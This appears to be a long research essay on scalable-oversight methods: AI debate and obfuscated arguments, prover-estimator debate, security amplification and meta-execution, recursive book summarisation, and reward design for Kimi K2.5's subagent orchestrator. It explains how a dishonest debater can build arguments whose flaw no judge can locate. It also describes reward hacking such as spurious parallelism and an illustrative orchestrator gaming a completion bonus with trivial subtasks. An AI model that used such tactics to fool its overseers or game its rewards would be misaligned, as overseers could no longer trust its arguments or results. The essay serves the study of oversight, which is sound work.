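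Dishonest debaters found many ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to block them. One trick was to make a set of claims that were each true but misleading together. The original rules required the honest debater to attack one of the claims, and none of them was wrong. The researchers added a question to every round about which answer the claims would support if all of them were accepted, so the honest debater could attack the step from the claims to the answer instead. In principle this deals with errors in how claims are combined, although Ought's judges show that people can examine a faulty step of this kind and still approve it.

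The researchers found no fix for obfuscated arguments, their term for arguments for a false answer that contain an error neither debater knows how to find. To build one, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about even odds of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends each of these two claims in the same way.

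A small piece of logic shows why this works. Let F be a false conclusion and A any statement that has a 50 per cent chance of being true. The debater claims that

1. A is true, and
2. if A is true, then F is true.

If A is false, the first claim is wrong. If A is true, the second is wrong, because F is false. Either way, exactly one claim is wrong, and anyone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The debater can then split each claim again using another statement with even odds, which gives four claims, one of them wrong. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims. Each is more than 99.9 per cent likely to be true, but together they imply F, which is false.

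The honest debater may know that F is false. A physicist, for example, might see it from a familiar way of solving such problems. But the dishonest argument relies on different questions, on which the physicist has no particular view, so the best reply is that there must be a mistake somewhere. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a clearer example from arithmetic. A quick test can show that a very large number isn't prime, but finding its factors may take far too much computation. A dishonest debater can claim that the number has no factors in one range, none in the next, and so on. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither can tell which.

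A judge who rejected every argument of this kind would also reject some honest ones, which can be just as long and depend on every step. A dishonest opponent can say of them, as truthfully as the honest debater did, "I can't tell you where the mistake is." In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, less than half the tree already had about 30 steps, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single step to reach the right verdict. The problem also arises only if the honest debater can't convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. The honest debater might be able to do this in the arithmetic case, because anyone can see that testing for primes is easier than finding factors, but there was no similar evidence in the physics cases.

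This is good evidence that skilled people can build such arguments on purpose, at least in physics, but weaker evidence about how common they would be in training. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

### A hundred steps at 99 per cent

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must hold, and a careful judge thinks each is 99 per cent likely to be sound. If the steps are independent, the chance that all are sound is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. The argument probably fails, but it would pass every rule in Ought's table because no single step looks weak.

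If an argument has a hundred steps, each 99 per cent likely to be sound, multiplying the probabilities is better than looking only at individual steps. But the result, about 37 per cent, is right only if the steps are independent. If the steps are either all sound or all wrong, the whole argument is 99 per cent likely to be sound. In an obfuscated argument, exactly one step is wrong and nobody knows which, so each step is still 99 per cent likely to be sound but the whole argument is certain to be wrong. A team that scores the steps one at a time sees the same hundred numbers in all three cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

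Spot checks don't help much either. Someone who examines 10 of the 100 steps perfectly has a 10 per cent chance of finding the bad one. With 1,024 steps the chance is about 1 per cent.

The same thing can happen in amplification without a dishonest debater. In a comment on the post, one of its authors explained that the equivalent is splitting a question into subquestions, some of which the model doesn't know how to answer. The model will answer them anyway. From the top, the resulting tree of subquestions may look just like one that splits the question sensibly and reaches the right answer, and the only sure way to tell them apart is to work through the entire tree.

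This leaves the team with two bad policies when its verdicts are used to train a model. If the team accepts long arguments with no visible flaw, the model is rewarded as much for obfuscated arguments as for sound ones, and the obfuscated ones are often easier to produce. If the team rejects them all, the model gets no reward for true conclusions that have no shorter justification. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust only arguments short enough to check by random sampling, or robust enough to hold up despite a few mistakes. They thought many important decisions had no justification of either kind.

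### Betting against the estimator

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that the honest side shouldn't have to find the flaw. In its game, a prover, Alice, defends an answer, and an estimator, Bob, only has to judge how likely claims are to be true.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob says how likely he thinks a "yes" is.
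2. Alice splits the claim into a few subclaims. Bob gives probabilities for these, including how likely they are to be wrong together.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and bets that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. She splits that subclaim in turn, and Bob gives probabilities for its parts. If these imply a different probability for the subclaim than he gave before, Alice wins the difference if she bet in the right direction and loses it if she didn't.
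5. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last small claim directly, which settles the final bet.

Bob loses whatever Alice wins. She also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger on average when Bob's first estimate agrees more closely with her answer.

Suppose Alice offers four subclaims for a false answer, knowing that exactly one is wrong but not which. Bob can give each subclaim a 75 per cent chance of being true and also say that exactly one is false, so he is consistent in thinking the answer wrong. Alice must then bet against one of his numbers. If she says that 75 per cent is too low, there is a three-in-four chance that the subclaim is true and Bob's number is 25 points too low, and a one-in-four chance that it is false and his number is 75 points too high. On average she gains 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75, which is zero. Obfuscation no longer helps Alice, because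 she can't expect to gain from a bet without knowing something Bob doesn't.

If Bob lies about a true claim, an honest Alice can use what she knows to bet against his worst estimate and follow it down the tree. Eventually he must either change his story, for which he is penalized, or face the human judge. The stakes rise each round so that her final win outweighs any earlier losses.

The main theorem makes both parts of this precise. In it, d is the number of rounds and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is how sensitive Alice's argument may be to small errors.

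- An honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does, if she can answer every subclaim and her argument is no more sensitive than ρ.
- For any strategy Alice might use, some Bob holds her average earnings to at most c/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here c is the share of questions she answers correctly, and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation.

So Alice does best by being right. The version of this theorem that Brown-Cohen and colleagues first posted, in June 2025, defined sensitivity in a way that made the proof fail. Three researchers who have since joined the paper found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

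The incentive can be very small. With ρ at 4 and three rounds, an Alice who is always right earns at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. If she is right 80 per cent of the time, Bob can limit her to about 0.0031 plus the margin, so the margin has to be well under a thousandth to guarantee that she earns more by always being right. The computation Bob needs grows with the inverse square of the margin and includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and over a billion for ten.

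The theorem also shows only that a good enough Bob exists, not that ordinary training would find him. The proof builds him with a procedure that requires the true answers, so nobody could run it on the hard questions people want to use debate for. And the proof assumes the human's final judgement is correct, so its guarantee doesn't hold if people are reliably wrong about certain small claims.

### Which arguments are stable enough?

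The first half of the theorem requires what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. An argument is stable with value ρ if, whenever each part has at most some small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. This must hold for every arrangement of the errors, including the most damaging one.

Suppose Alice defends a passenger forecast with 30 comparable transit lines, 20 of which support it. The forecast stands if most of the lines support it, so at least five of those 20 would have to be misreported for it to fall. That is a quarter of them, so ρ is 4. If each line has a 1 per cent chance of being misreported, the chance that the forecast falls is at most 4 per cent. For an argument with 100 steps that must all hold, ρ is 100, and a 1 per cent chance of error in each step can mean a 100 per cent chance of error in the whole argument.

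A dishonest Bob can give the same reply that an honest Bob gives to the second kind of argument. When Alice presents a correct proof of 100 steps, he says that one step is wrong but he doesn't know which. He has lied completely about the conclusion, but his probability for each step is only one percentage point too low, so Alice wins almost nothing by exposing him. The protocol provides no way to distinguish this case from a real obfuscated argument, and Alice isn't rewarded in either.

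Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that stability is therefore a condition for usefulness, not for safety. If Alice has only unstable arguments, she can't gain by lying, but she can't reliably gain by telling the truth either. They think it is natural to distrust a conclusion that depends on many imprecise human judgements all being right. Mathematical proofs do depend on every step, so the researchers suggest that Alice could supply a version of the proof for a computer to check.

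Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but not persuaded that it did much about the original problem. In comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), she wrote that the protocol didn't solve the examples in the 2020 post. She argued that one could always have blocked obfuscated arguments by ignoring every argument that might be one, and that the hard part was to do this while still accepting honest arguments that look similar. Her criticism seems fair, though the theorem does more than ignore suspicious arguments. It shows how to reward the stable ones without working through the whole tree.

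A later protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), limits how sensitive an argument can be. Alice states which subclaims are true, and Bob calculates her argument's sensitivity. If it is too high, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with odds that favour the ones that matter most, and the debate continues there. If Alice cites 20 of the 30 transit lines to support a false claim about the majority, at least five of her 20 subclaims must be false, so a random pick catches a false one at least a quarter of the time. If she cites 50 lines out of 99, a single error would overturn the majority. Bob would have to check all 50, so the rules forbid this argument.

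Over d rounds, Bob has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of catching a lie, and he can repeat the debate until he is confident. With three rounds of 99 subclaims each and ρ at 4, the chance is at least 1 in 64, even though the full tree has 970,299 small claims at the bottom. Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false or estimate how likely they are. The guarantee holds for each question, whereas the earlier theorem covers only the average. Each debater also does best by being honest, whatever the other one does.

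Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that learns about human judgement only by asking for verdicts can do much better. To be right at least 90 per cent of the time about whether 100 separate claims are all true, a checker needs at least 80 verdicts, even with an honest Bob to help. So the arguments that prover-estimator debate leaves out are hard for any protocol of this kind. A better method would have to use something more, such as knowledge of how people reach their judgements or the limits on Alice's computing power. Li and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

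### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play the prover-estimator game. They used small Llama models, with one, three and eight billion parameters, and questions about long passages of text. A stronger model replaced the human judge. They trained the estimator on that model's verdicts on the subclaims, and the prover with reinforcement learning.

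The models learned very little. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 throughout, and its prover barely changed its behaviour and mostly lost. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave almost everything a probability near 0.5.

Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can learn, and say that scale alone doesn't explain it. That is hard to judge because they list small models and short debates among their limitations, and they also found the stronger model's verdicts noisy. The result does show that training models on the game won't necessarily produce the theorem's equilibrium. They didn't test arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, and their models never played well enough to invent one.

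## Can a system be made harder to fool than the people and models in it?

Prover-estimator debate guarantees nothing if people are reliably wrong about the small claims they judge at the end. Christiano has worked on this kind of weakness since at least 2016. A trick, a threat or a very strange input can make a sensible person behave badly, and a model that learns from that person, by copying or by reward, will probably behave badly on the same inputs. Security amplification is meant to remove these weaknesses by combining copies of an agent into a team.

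### Multiplying the difficulty

Teamwork can correct failures that happen by chance. Christiano imagined that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. In a large team of his copies, two would very probably not feel the urge on the same day, so the others could overrule the one who did. He calls this reliability amplification. It doesn't help against a clever argument for sabotaging the team, because an argument that persuades one copy will persuade every copy that reads it.

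He therefore measures an agent's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes it behave badly. If this is hard enough, nobody will find one in practice. Each round of security amplification is supposed to multiply the difficulty. If an attacker initially needs 1,000 tries and each round makes the search ten times harder, the attacker needs a billion tries after six rounds. If each round only added 1,000 tries, the total would be 7,000, which a computer could easily make.

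Distillation has to follow each round, because otherwise the work required would grow exponentially. The team doesn't have to become more capable, since the aim is only to remove weaknesses that came from the person. The first agent has to be fairly secure already. Christiano thought people were, because other people can't reliably exploit them.

If this worked, even a weak overseer could safely score the results of a very large search. Dai had asked how anyone could secure a system against an attacker smarter than its defenders. He knew of two methods, proving the system secure and finding its holes before the attacker does, but the second fails if the attacker is even slightly smarter. Christiano's construction would have to close holes that nobody on the team has found.

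He also argued that security amplification can't by itself protect an overseer from the model it is training, because distillation already requires an overseer that knows what the model knows. Yet security amplification was also his main hope for fixing the overseer's security holes. These positions are compatible if informed oversight handles what the model hides and security amplification handles what would mislead the person anyway. The defence then needs both, and neither is solved.

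### Working without looking

Christiano's proposed construction, meta-execution, uses pointers, which are labels that let a copy handle pieces of data without reading them. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives the example of a copy working out 351 × 5,019. The copy needs help with 300 × 5,019, so it replaces both numbers with pointers and sends the question on. The next copy sees only "What is #1 × #2?" It can open either pointer, or ask another copy whether #1 equals 1 without opening them.

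In ordinary amplification, H reads the question and decides what to do next. In meta-execution, a team of copies works out what H should do next, so that nobody has to read the question:

1. The system stores the input as a tree of messages, each with a little text and some pointers to other messages. At the top is a question about what an agent should do with this input.
2. A copy sees the top message but not what is behind its pointers. It can open a pointer, start a new copy, send a question to a copy, or reply and finish.
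3. The questions it sends can contain pointers. Whoever receives one sees only that question, and has the same four options.
4. Replies can contain pointers too, so a copy can use a long reply without reading it.
5. At the end, the copies turn the top reply into an output one small piece at a time. They may ask for its first character, then for the rest, and settle any doubt with yes-or-no questions.

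A fixed budget of, say, a billion operations keeps this from running forever. A copy uses one operation each time it looks at something or sends a message, and it passes on part of its budget with each question.

Some copies see small pieces of the original input. Everything else a copy reads was written by another copy, which was trying to avoid writing anything dangerous. An attacker who controls only the input has to get the attack through all the copies' choices about what to write.

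### Three ways to attack it

Christiano tried the idea on three imaginary weaknesses. In one, an agent fails badly whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". The team doesn't know this, so it can't filter the phrase out. With meta-execution, a separate copy of the agent might handle each word, and another might work with a sentence made of pointers to those copies. The team could then understand the sentence without any single copy reading all of it.

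The agent might also fail if it only thinks of the phrase, for instance while guessing how a sentence will end. Christiano suggested that copies could vary their wording at random, which would make it hard for an attacker to force a particular unusual phrase. The phrase would still occasionally come up by accident in a long computation, but reliability amplification can deal with that. The method fails if the phrase that causes the failure is a common one, such as "one more". This is the most convincing of his cases, because the attack depends on exact wording, which the team can easily change.

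Rewording does much less against an argument that is more persuasive than it should be, because somebody eventually has to evaluate the argument. A copy could ask whether conclusion #1 follows from premises #2 and #3, and judge the pattern of the reasoning without its rhetoric. If the argument still convinces the team, the trick may be inside a single step, which the team can break down in the same way. Or the team may be wrong about whether a series of steps like this should convince anyone.

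The latter possibility could produce what Christiano called a kind of fixed point. An argument convinces H, an abstract description of how it did so also convinces H, as does a description of that second judgement, and so on at every level. More rounds of amplification would never expose such an argument, so fooling the team could never be harder than finding one. If an attacker can find one in a million tries, security in the earlier example stops growing after the third round, and the remaining three rounds add none.

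Christiano couldn't think of a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that one would count as a flaw, since an argument that survives so much scrutiny seems to convince people for reasons they endorse. But mild examples are easy to think of. Suppose H believes that a coin is due to land tails after five heads. An argument that relies on this belief will convince H, and so will its abstract form, because H accepts the rule that runs even out. Asking H to review the judgement doesn't help, since H applies the same rule again. H might drop the belief after a good explanation, but somebody on the team would have to supply it. A mistake like this wouldn't turn H against the team, but a model could still learn to exploit it.

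Christiano's third case is an intuition that nobody can break down into parts. For example, a thought experiment about torture in simulated worlds might make a person panic and give an irrational answer. The team can ask the question in many slightly different ways, look for reasons why the intuition might be unreliable, and treat the reaction as one piece of evidence among several. These precautions protect against a single badly worded question, but if the intuition itself is wrong, every version will get the same wrong answer, and the team will have to rely on other evidence to outweigh it.

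### Pieces too simple to carry an attack

In a later essay, Christiano argued that breaking up questions should make a team secure more generally. If every attack on a person needs some minimum complexity, and the team can split any complicated question into pieces below that minimum, then no copy ever sees an attack. An attack on the whole team would have to be more complicated than the simplest attack on one person. The next round can then use the whole team as a single agent in building a bigger team.

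To make this precise, he imagined asking a careful person to pick questions at random. If µ(Q) is the probability of picking question Q, then the complexity of Q is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With logarithms to base 2, a question that comes up once in a thousand picks has a complexity of about 10 bits, and one that comes up once in a billion has about 30. Half the time, the person picks a question and then takes one of the subquestions that arise in answering it. A subquestion is therefore common if it helps answer many questions. For example, "When did #1 happen?" might help to decide whether #1 caused the Great Depression, or whether #1 was a consequence of the Spanish flu.

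Suppose each question has 16 subquestions. The person takes this route half the time and then picks one of the 16, so each question adds 1/32 of its probability to each of its subquestions. A subquestion that arises from only one question could be 32 times rarer than that question, and so more complex by 5 bits. If it arises from more than 32 equally common questions, it is more common than any of them, and so simpler. Splitting a question produces simpler subquestions only if someone who sees a subquestion can't easily guess which question it came from. Christiano did not think this was the right definition of complexity, and hoped someone would find a better one.

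People could test part of Christiano's argument. Someone who tries a new question every 30 seconds during working hours gets through about 200,000 a year, so ten people could try two million. Christiano guessed that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random picking would. If they were 50 times as efficient, the ten could do the work of 100 million (10⁸) random picks in a year. He would feel fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ questions contained no attack on a careful overseer, but quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He didn't know where between those numbers attacks would start to appear.

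### How much may one copy read?

This argument led people to distinguish two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day and can read as much of the question as that time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer answers only questions from a fixed, limited set and passes everything else along behind pointers. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a limit of 10⁸ questions would cover every two-word phrase, and a limit of 10³⁰ would cover every seven-word phrase but not every eight-word phrase. Ordinary English is more predictable than arbitrary strings of words, so these limits allow roughly 10 to 38 words of it.

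In principle, one could write down what the person does with every question in such a set and use the list in place of the person. This makes the overseer much easier to inspect, but the team can then do a task only if enough copies of the list could do it together. The problem of universality is whether they could do everything that matters. Christiano accepted that such a team would lack some knowledge and skills that individual people have, but hoped that it could still become arbitrarily intelligent with enough copies.

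A high-bandwidth overseer preserves more of what people know, including common sense they couldn't write down. But it is also more exposed to attack, and a copy that falls for an attack can pass it on to others. The danger grows with the number of copies. Hubinger thought a low-bandwidth overseer was unlikely to compete with less careful systems, and preferred to filter out strange inputs. Christiano was evenly split between high and low bandwidth when Dai last heard from him on the subject.

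### What a translator knows

Dai's translation example shows a drawback of low bandwidth. Someone who has learned French from thousands of sentences may translate well without being able to explain how. They can use that knowledge only when they read a whole sentence, so it is lost if each copy of the translator sees only one or two words.

Christiano agreed, but proposed breaking the task down anyway. Translation quality would fall, and after enough rounds the team might know no French at all and have to consult a dictionary. He hoped the team could then relearn the language from outside sources, as it would learn any other fact about the world.

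Christiano also thought small pieces could do more than Dai expected. To translate a sentence about unruly children in a class, a copy could try each place where the sentence divides into two phrases. Other copies would list the plausible meanings of each phrase, and others would judge which meanings fit together. The copies could also look up similar constructions in a database. Dai objected that this requires a good theory of linguistics, which may be harder for machines to learn than translation itself. If the theory is wrong, all the copies will make the same mistake. It is also unclear which of thousands of small judgements the team should change when a customer complains about a sentence. Christiano acknowledged that amplification works only if machines can learn the intermediate skills too.

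Christiano had some evidence from another task that seems to need a view of the whole. In three rounds of an informal game, two debaters tried to convince a judge who couldn't see an image of what it showed. The claim that the image showed a cat, because it had pointy ears, led to claims about the angle between two lines and finally to a claim about a single pixel, which the judge could look at. He believed that the honest debater could win quite easily. Three informal rounds are weak evidence, though, and recognising a cat may not be much like hearing the tone of a sentence. Ought's judges had trouble with tone in short quotes from film reviews.

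Dai was more concerned about interpreting requests than about French. To help someone, an assistant has to work out what they mean, notice when a request is ambiguous, and know what they would object to. People do much of this without knowing how. An overseer made of small pieces might take requests too literally and not realise it. It could try to learn how to interpret them from people outside the system, but Dai saw the same dilemma there, since large pieces of conversation might corrupt those people and small ones would leave out most of what they know.

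Part of this disagreement was about words. Christiano wanted the overseer to be "corrigible", meaning honest, cooperative and not trying to escape correction. An assistant that misunderstands its user can still be corrigible in this sense, and could become more competent as the team grows. Dai later noted that he had been using the word in a more demanding sense. Christiano's distinction helps if the main fear is that the system will turn against people, but it helps less with reward hacking, because an honest overseer that misunderstands the request will still give high marks to the wrong answers.

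### What stays open to attack

Christiano later added to his 2016 essay that meta-execution clearly can't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible. He had always accepted that it removes only weaknesses that come from the person, not those that training introduces. Suppose the team could withstand a billion attempts to fool it, but a model trained to imitate it has a new blind spot that an attacker can find in 10,000. The model is then much easier to fool than the team.

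Greater ability doesn't seem to remove such blind spots. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, cites attacks that work very well against game-playing systems like AlphaZero, which are far better than any human player. It warns that worst-case performance may continue to lag behind average performance. Christiano's plan needs some other method to deal with this gap after every round of distillation.

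Dai also pointed out that splitting up a task is rather like programming, in that the person doing it can make mistakes, and meta-execution requires a lot of splitting. In one of Christiano's own examples, a copy asks, "What does the user want?", gets a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions sound harmless, but together they make the system pursue an imperfect guess about the user's values as hard as it can, even if that means resisting correction. Christiano thought the copy should instead ask what it should do, given its best guess about the user's values, because the answer could then be to find out more. He said that to avoid such mistakes, the people involved need to understand which kinds of optimisation are dangerous, and that good sense alone won't be enough.

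Ought describes how such mistakes spread. If the copy at the top chooses a bad way to split the task, the whole answer is wrong. A copy further down can also make it wrong if the copies above it trust its reply too much. Ought suggests letting copies examine a record of the whole computation, for example to check whether it included a search through more than a million options. But the record is enormous, so they would have to examine it in small pieces too, and a team that can't yet reason well in small pieces may be unable to find out why.

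Small pieces can also be harmful in combination. A researcher at ARC, the Alignment Research Center, makes this point about a different project, which tries to predict a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. No single neuron can be deceptive, so checking a network one neuron at a time would miss deception, which depends on how the neurons interact. The pieces have to be harmless individually and also unable to "conspire". Meta-execution has a similar weakness, even if every copy is honest. No single claim in an obfuscated argument would upset or mislead the copy who reads it, so a defence against attacks on individual copies wouldn't catch the argument.

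### Has anyone tested it?

Christiano thought that people could test much of this without waiting for better AI, by playing the part of the copies themselves. They could compare decisions made through pointers with decisions made directly. Or an experimenter could choose a simple idea and see whether a team can make good decisions without any member coming across it, even when an attacker tries to introduce it. Christiano had spent part of a summer using meta-execution in a programming project, which made him more optimistic about the general claims but left him unsure whether it was a practical way to automate programming.

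Nobody appears to have published results from either test. Years later, a reader of his essay searched for both terms on the forum that hosted many of these discussions and found one passing mention in three years. Another reader compared the approach to building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and doubted that the bureaucracy would behave well.

Newer evidence about dividing up translation is of a different kind. At Google, Briakou, Luo and colleagues (2024) had the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro translate long texts in stages, from background research and a first draft to revision and proofreading. Across ten language pairs, this produced much better translations than asking for one directly. Wu, Aycock and Monz re-examined the method in *Please Translate Again* (2025) and found no clear evidence that the improvement came from splitting up the task.

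Neither experiment settles the argument between Dai and Christiano, because dividing translation into stages doesn't require hiding the text from the translator. To test Dai's point, an experimenter could give each copy of a model only a few words and compare the result with what the same model produces after reading the whole text. Testing Christiano's point would also require an attacker who searches for texts that mislead each arrangement, and a count of the tries each search takes.

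## What have models learned when trained to divide up work?

Developers have used rewards to train models in systems that divide up work, though these systems are much simpler than meta-execution. In 2021 OpenAI trained a language model to summarise novels by summarising short passages and then summarising the summaries. In 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, a model trained to split up tasks and assign the parts to other models. Moonshot describes a clear case of reward hacking, but not the kind Dai worried about. OpenAI's project was much closer to amplification, but OpenAI did not set it up to detect hacking.

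### Summaries of summaries

It took a person more than 12 hours to read one of the books in OpenAI's project, and over an hour more to summarise it. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, avoided most of this work by splitting the task:

1. A program cuts the book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word).
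2. The model summarises each passage, using its summaries of earlier passages as context.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries together, and the model summarises the result.
4. This usually happens twice more, until a single summary covers the whole book.

Christiano was one of the researchers, and the team described the method as a form of amplification. It differed from standard amplification mainly in that a fixed program split up the book and training started with the smallest pieces. The team also never distilled the process into a model that summarises a book in one step.

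The model first learned by copying summaries that people had written. Raters then compared pairs of its own summaries, and a reward model learned to predict which one they would prefer. Reinforcement learning trained the summariser on those predictions, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. In a test on single passages, a model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons did clearly better than one trained on 20,000 written summaries. Comparisons also took about a third as long to collect as written summaries. These results give a strong practical reason to train with rewards, even if doing so risks reward hacking.

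Each summary earned its own reward, and no reward passed between levels. The model therefore gained nothing from misleadingly summarizing a passage to make a later summary look better. Amplification wouldn't have this protection if it rewarded copies of the model for the whole team's success.

### How the errors built up

To test the method, the researchers chose 40 popular books from 2020 that the model had never seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and scored the other summaries out of seven. More than 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored six, and more than 15 per cent scored five. People's summaries sometimes got the same scores but were much better on average. The model's summaries often read like lists of events.

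Summaries of whole books scored lower than the model's work at any single step. One would expect this if errors too small to worry a rater individually add up, as they did in the passenger forecast built from twenty slightly inflated figures.

Some errors came from missing context. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only that passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Raters at the next level couldn't correct this, because Wu and colleagues told them to judge each summary only against the text the model had been given. Above the first level, that text was the model's own earlier summaries, so a rater would have to treat the proposal as fact.

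The researchers would have preferred to let raters consult the book when something looked wrong, but their models could take in only about 2,000 tokens at a time, and checking the book would have made the raters' job harder. Consulting the book might have fixed the problem with the marriage proposal, but it would help less with a theme spread thinly across many chapters. A growing resentment between two characters can be central to a novel even if no single sign of it is important enough to include in a chapter summary.

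Training on all levels of the tree also helped less than the team had hoped. The best model trained this way did about as well as one trained only on the opening passages of each book and the first summary that combined them. After more training on the full tree, the largest model got noticeably worse at every level. Raters agreed with each other less when working from incoherent summaries, so the training signal was probably noisier higher up the tree. But Wu and colleagues had no good explanation for the decline, and could not rule out a bug or chance.

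### Did the model exploit its raters?

The researchers did guard against one obvious hack, writing longer summaries. Raters may prefer these because they contain more information, which would encourage the model to write as much as the rules allow. The researchers therefore asked raters how good each summary was for its length, and found that length then had little effect on the raters' judgements.

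At some point in reinforcement learning, the model also began to strongly favour summaries that opened by saying that a character "reflects". The reward model may have scored this phrase too highly, or training may have made the summaries less varied. The researchers thought the second explanation was more likely, and they started each new round of reinforcement learning from a model trained only by imitation.

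The gap between the scores for single steps and those for whole books is only a weak hint of reward hacking, because an honest model whose errors accumulate would produce the same gap. The usual sign of hacking here would be step scores that rise during training while book scores fall. The largest model's decline doesn't fit this pattern, because its step scores fell too. The model therefore probably hadn't learned to fool the raters, but it could still have learned to exploit the reward model that stood in for them. The researchers found no large drop in the reward model's accuracy on the lower levels and suspected another cause.

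A separate test gives some evidence that the summaries were useful. Another model answered questions about books and films using only the summaries, and its results were competitive with those of systems built for the task. Its answers would probably have been worse if the summariser had learned only to sound good. The test doesn't rule out subtler exploitation, such as leaving out whatever raters found confusing.

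### Paying a model to delegate

Moonshot trained K2.5 to act as an orchestrator, a model that decides how to split a task and creates subagents to work on the parts. It can use up to 100 subagents and make 1,500 tool calls, such as web searches. Only the orchestrator learned. The subagents were frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator received their replies much like search results.

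In its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot explains that it froze the subagents because the final result says little about what each of them did. A right answer doesn't show that every subagent did its job well, and a wrong one doesn't show that they all failed. The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × parallelism + λ₂ × completion + performance

Performance measures how good the final answer is. The parallelism term rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, and the completion term rewards it when they finish their subtasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much these two bonuses count.

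Moonshot added the parallelism bonus to prevent "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator does all the work itself. An orchestrator that is still bad at delegating may get better results alone, so it never gets the practice it needs to improve. But rewarding the orchestrator for creating subagents encourages what Moonshot calls "spurious parallelism" and considers reward hacking. The orchestrator earns the bonus by creating many subagents without splitting the task meaningfully.

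The completion bonus is meant to prevent this, since a subagent is less likely to finish a task that makes no sense. Moonshot also reduces both weights to zero over the course of training, so that by the end only performance is rewarded. Its announcement of the model on the Kimi website says this encourages parallel work early on and then shifts the focus to success at the task.

A third safeguard is that Moonshot measures time in "critical steps", which for each stage of the work are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent. Suppose a task needs 40 searches. If the orchestrator takes one step to divide them equally among four subagents, the total is 1 + 10 = 11 critical steps. If it gives 37 searches to one subagent and one to each of the others, the total is 38. Adding 20 idle subagents to the equal split leaves the total at 11, so on this measure the orchestrator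 neither gains nor loses by creating them.

The trained system divided up work in ways that improved its results, rather than only collecting bonuses. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, K2.5 scored 78.4 per cent with subagents and 60.6 per cent without. On WideSearch, which requires gathering many facts, subagents raised its score from 72.7 to 79.0 per cent, and it reached a given level of accuracy three to four and a half times as fast. These results don't show which safeguard mattered. In describing the reward, Moonshot doesn't give a rate for spurious parallelism or make clear whether it saw the problem in training or only anticipated it.

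### Could the completion bonus be hacked too?

The orchestrator chooses the subtasks, so it can choose ones that are easy to finish. Moonshot describes the completion term as the subagents' finish rate, but doesn't explain there how it decides that a subtask is finished. If the check doesn't consider whether the subtask was worth doing, an orchestrator could have 20 subagents each look up a trivial fact and earn both bonuses.

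The table compares three strategies. The numbers are invented because Moonshot does not give its weights. A genuine split uses five subagents on hard parts of the task. The other two strategies create 20 subagents that contribute nothing, so the orchestrator has to solve the task alone.

| | Genuine split | Empty subtasks | Easy subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallelism | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Completion | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
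| Performance | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reward with only the parallelism bonus (λ₁ = 0.3) | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Reward with both bonuses (λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.3) | 1.02 | 0.83 | 1.10 |
| Reward with no bonuses | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The completion bonus removes the incentive to create empty subtasks, but easy subtasks now earn more reward than a genuine split. In this example, lowering both weights below about 0.21 makes the genuine split the best strategy. Gradually removing the bonuses therefore seems a better safeguard than the completion bonus.

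Removing the bonuses may not correct every bad habit, though. Easy subtasks then earn nothing extra, but the count of critical steps doesn't penalise them either, as long as they finish before the useful ones. An orchestrator that learned early in training to create too many subagents might have little incentive to stop.

*SwarmBench* (2026), a later comparison, is weakly consistent with this. It tested several models as orchestrators and measured how many subagents they ran at once and how much time this saved. K2.5 ran the most, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. K2.5 may still run extra subagents because of the parallelism bonus. But the extra subagents could also have been doing useful work that K2.5 had divided unevenly, and a Qwen model also ran unusually many.

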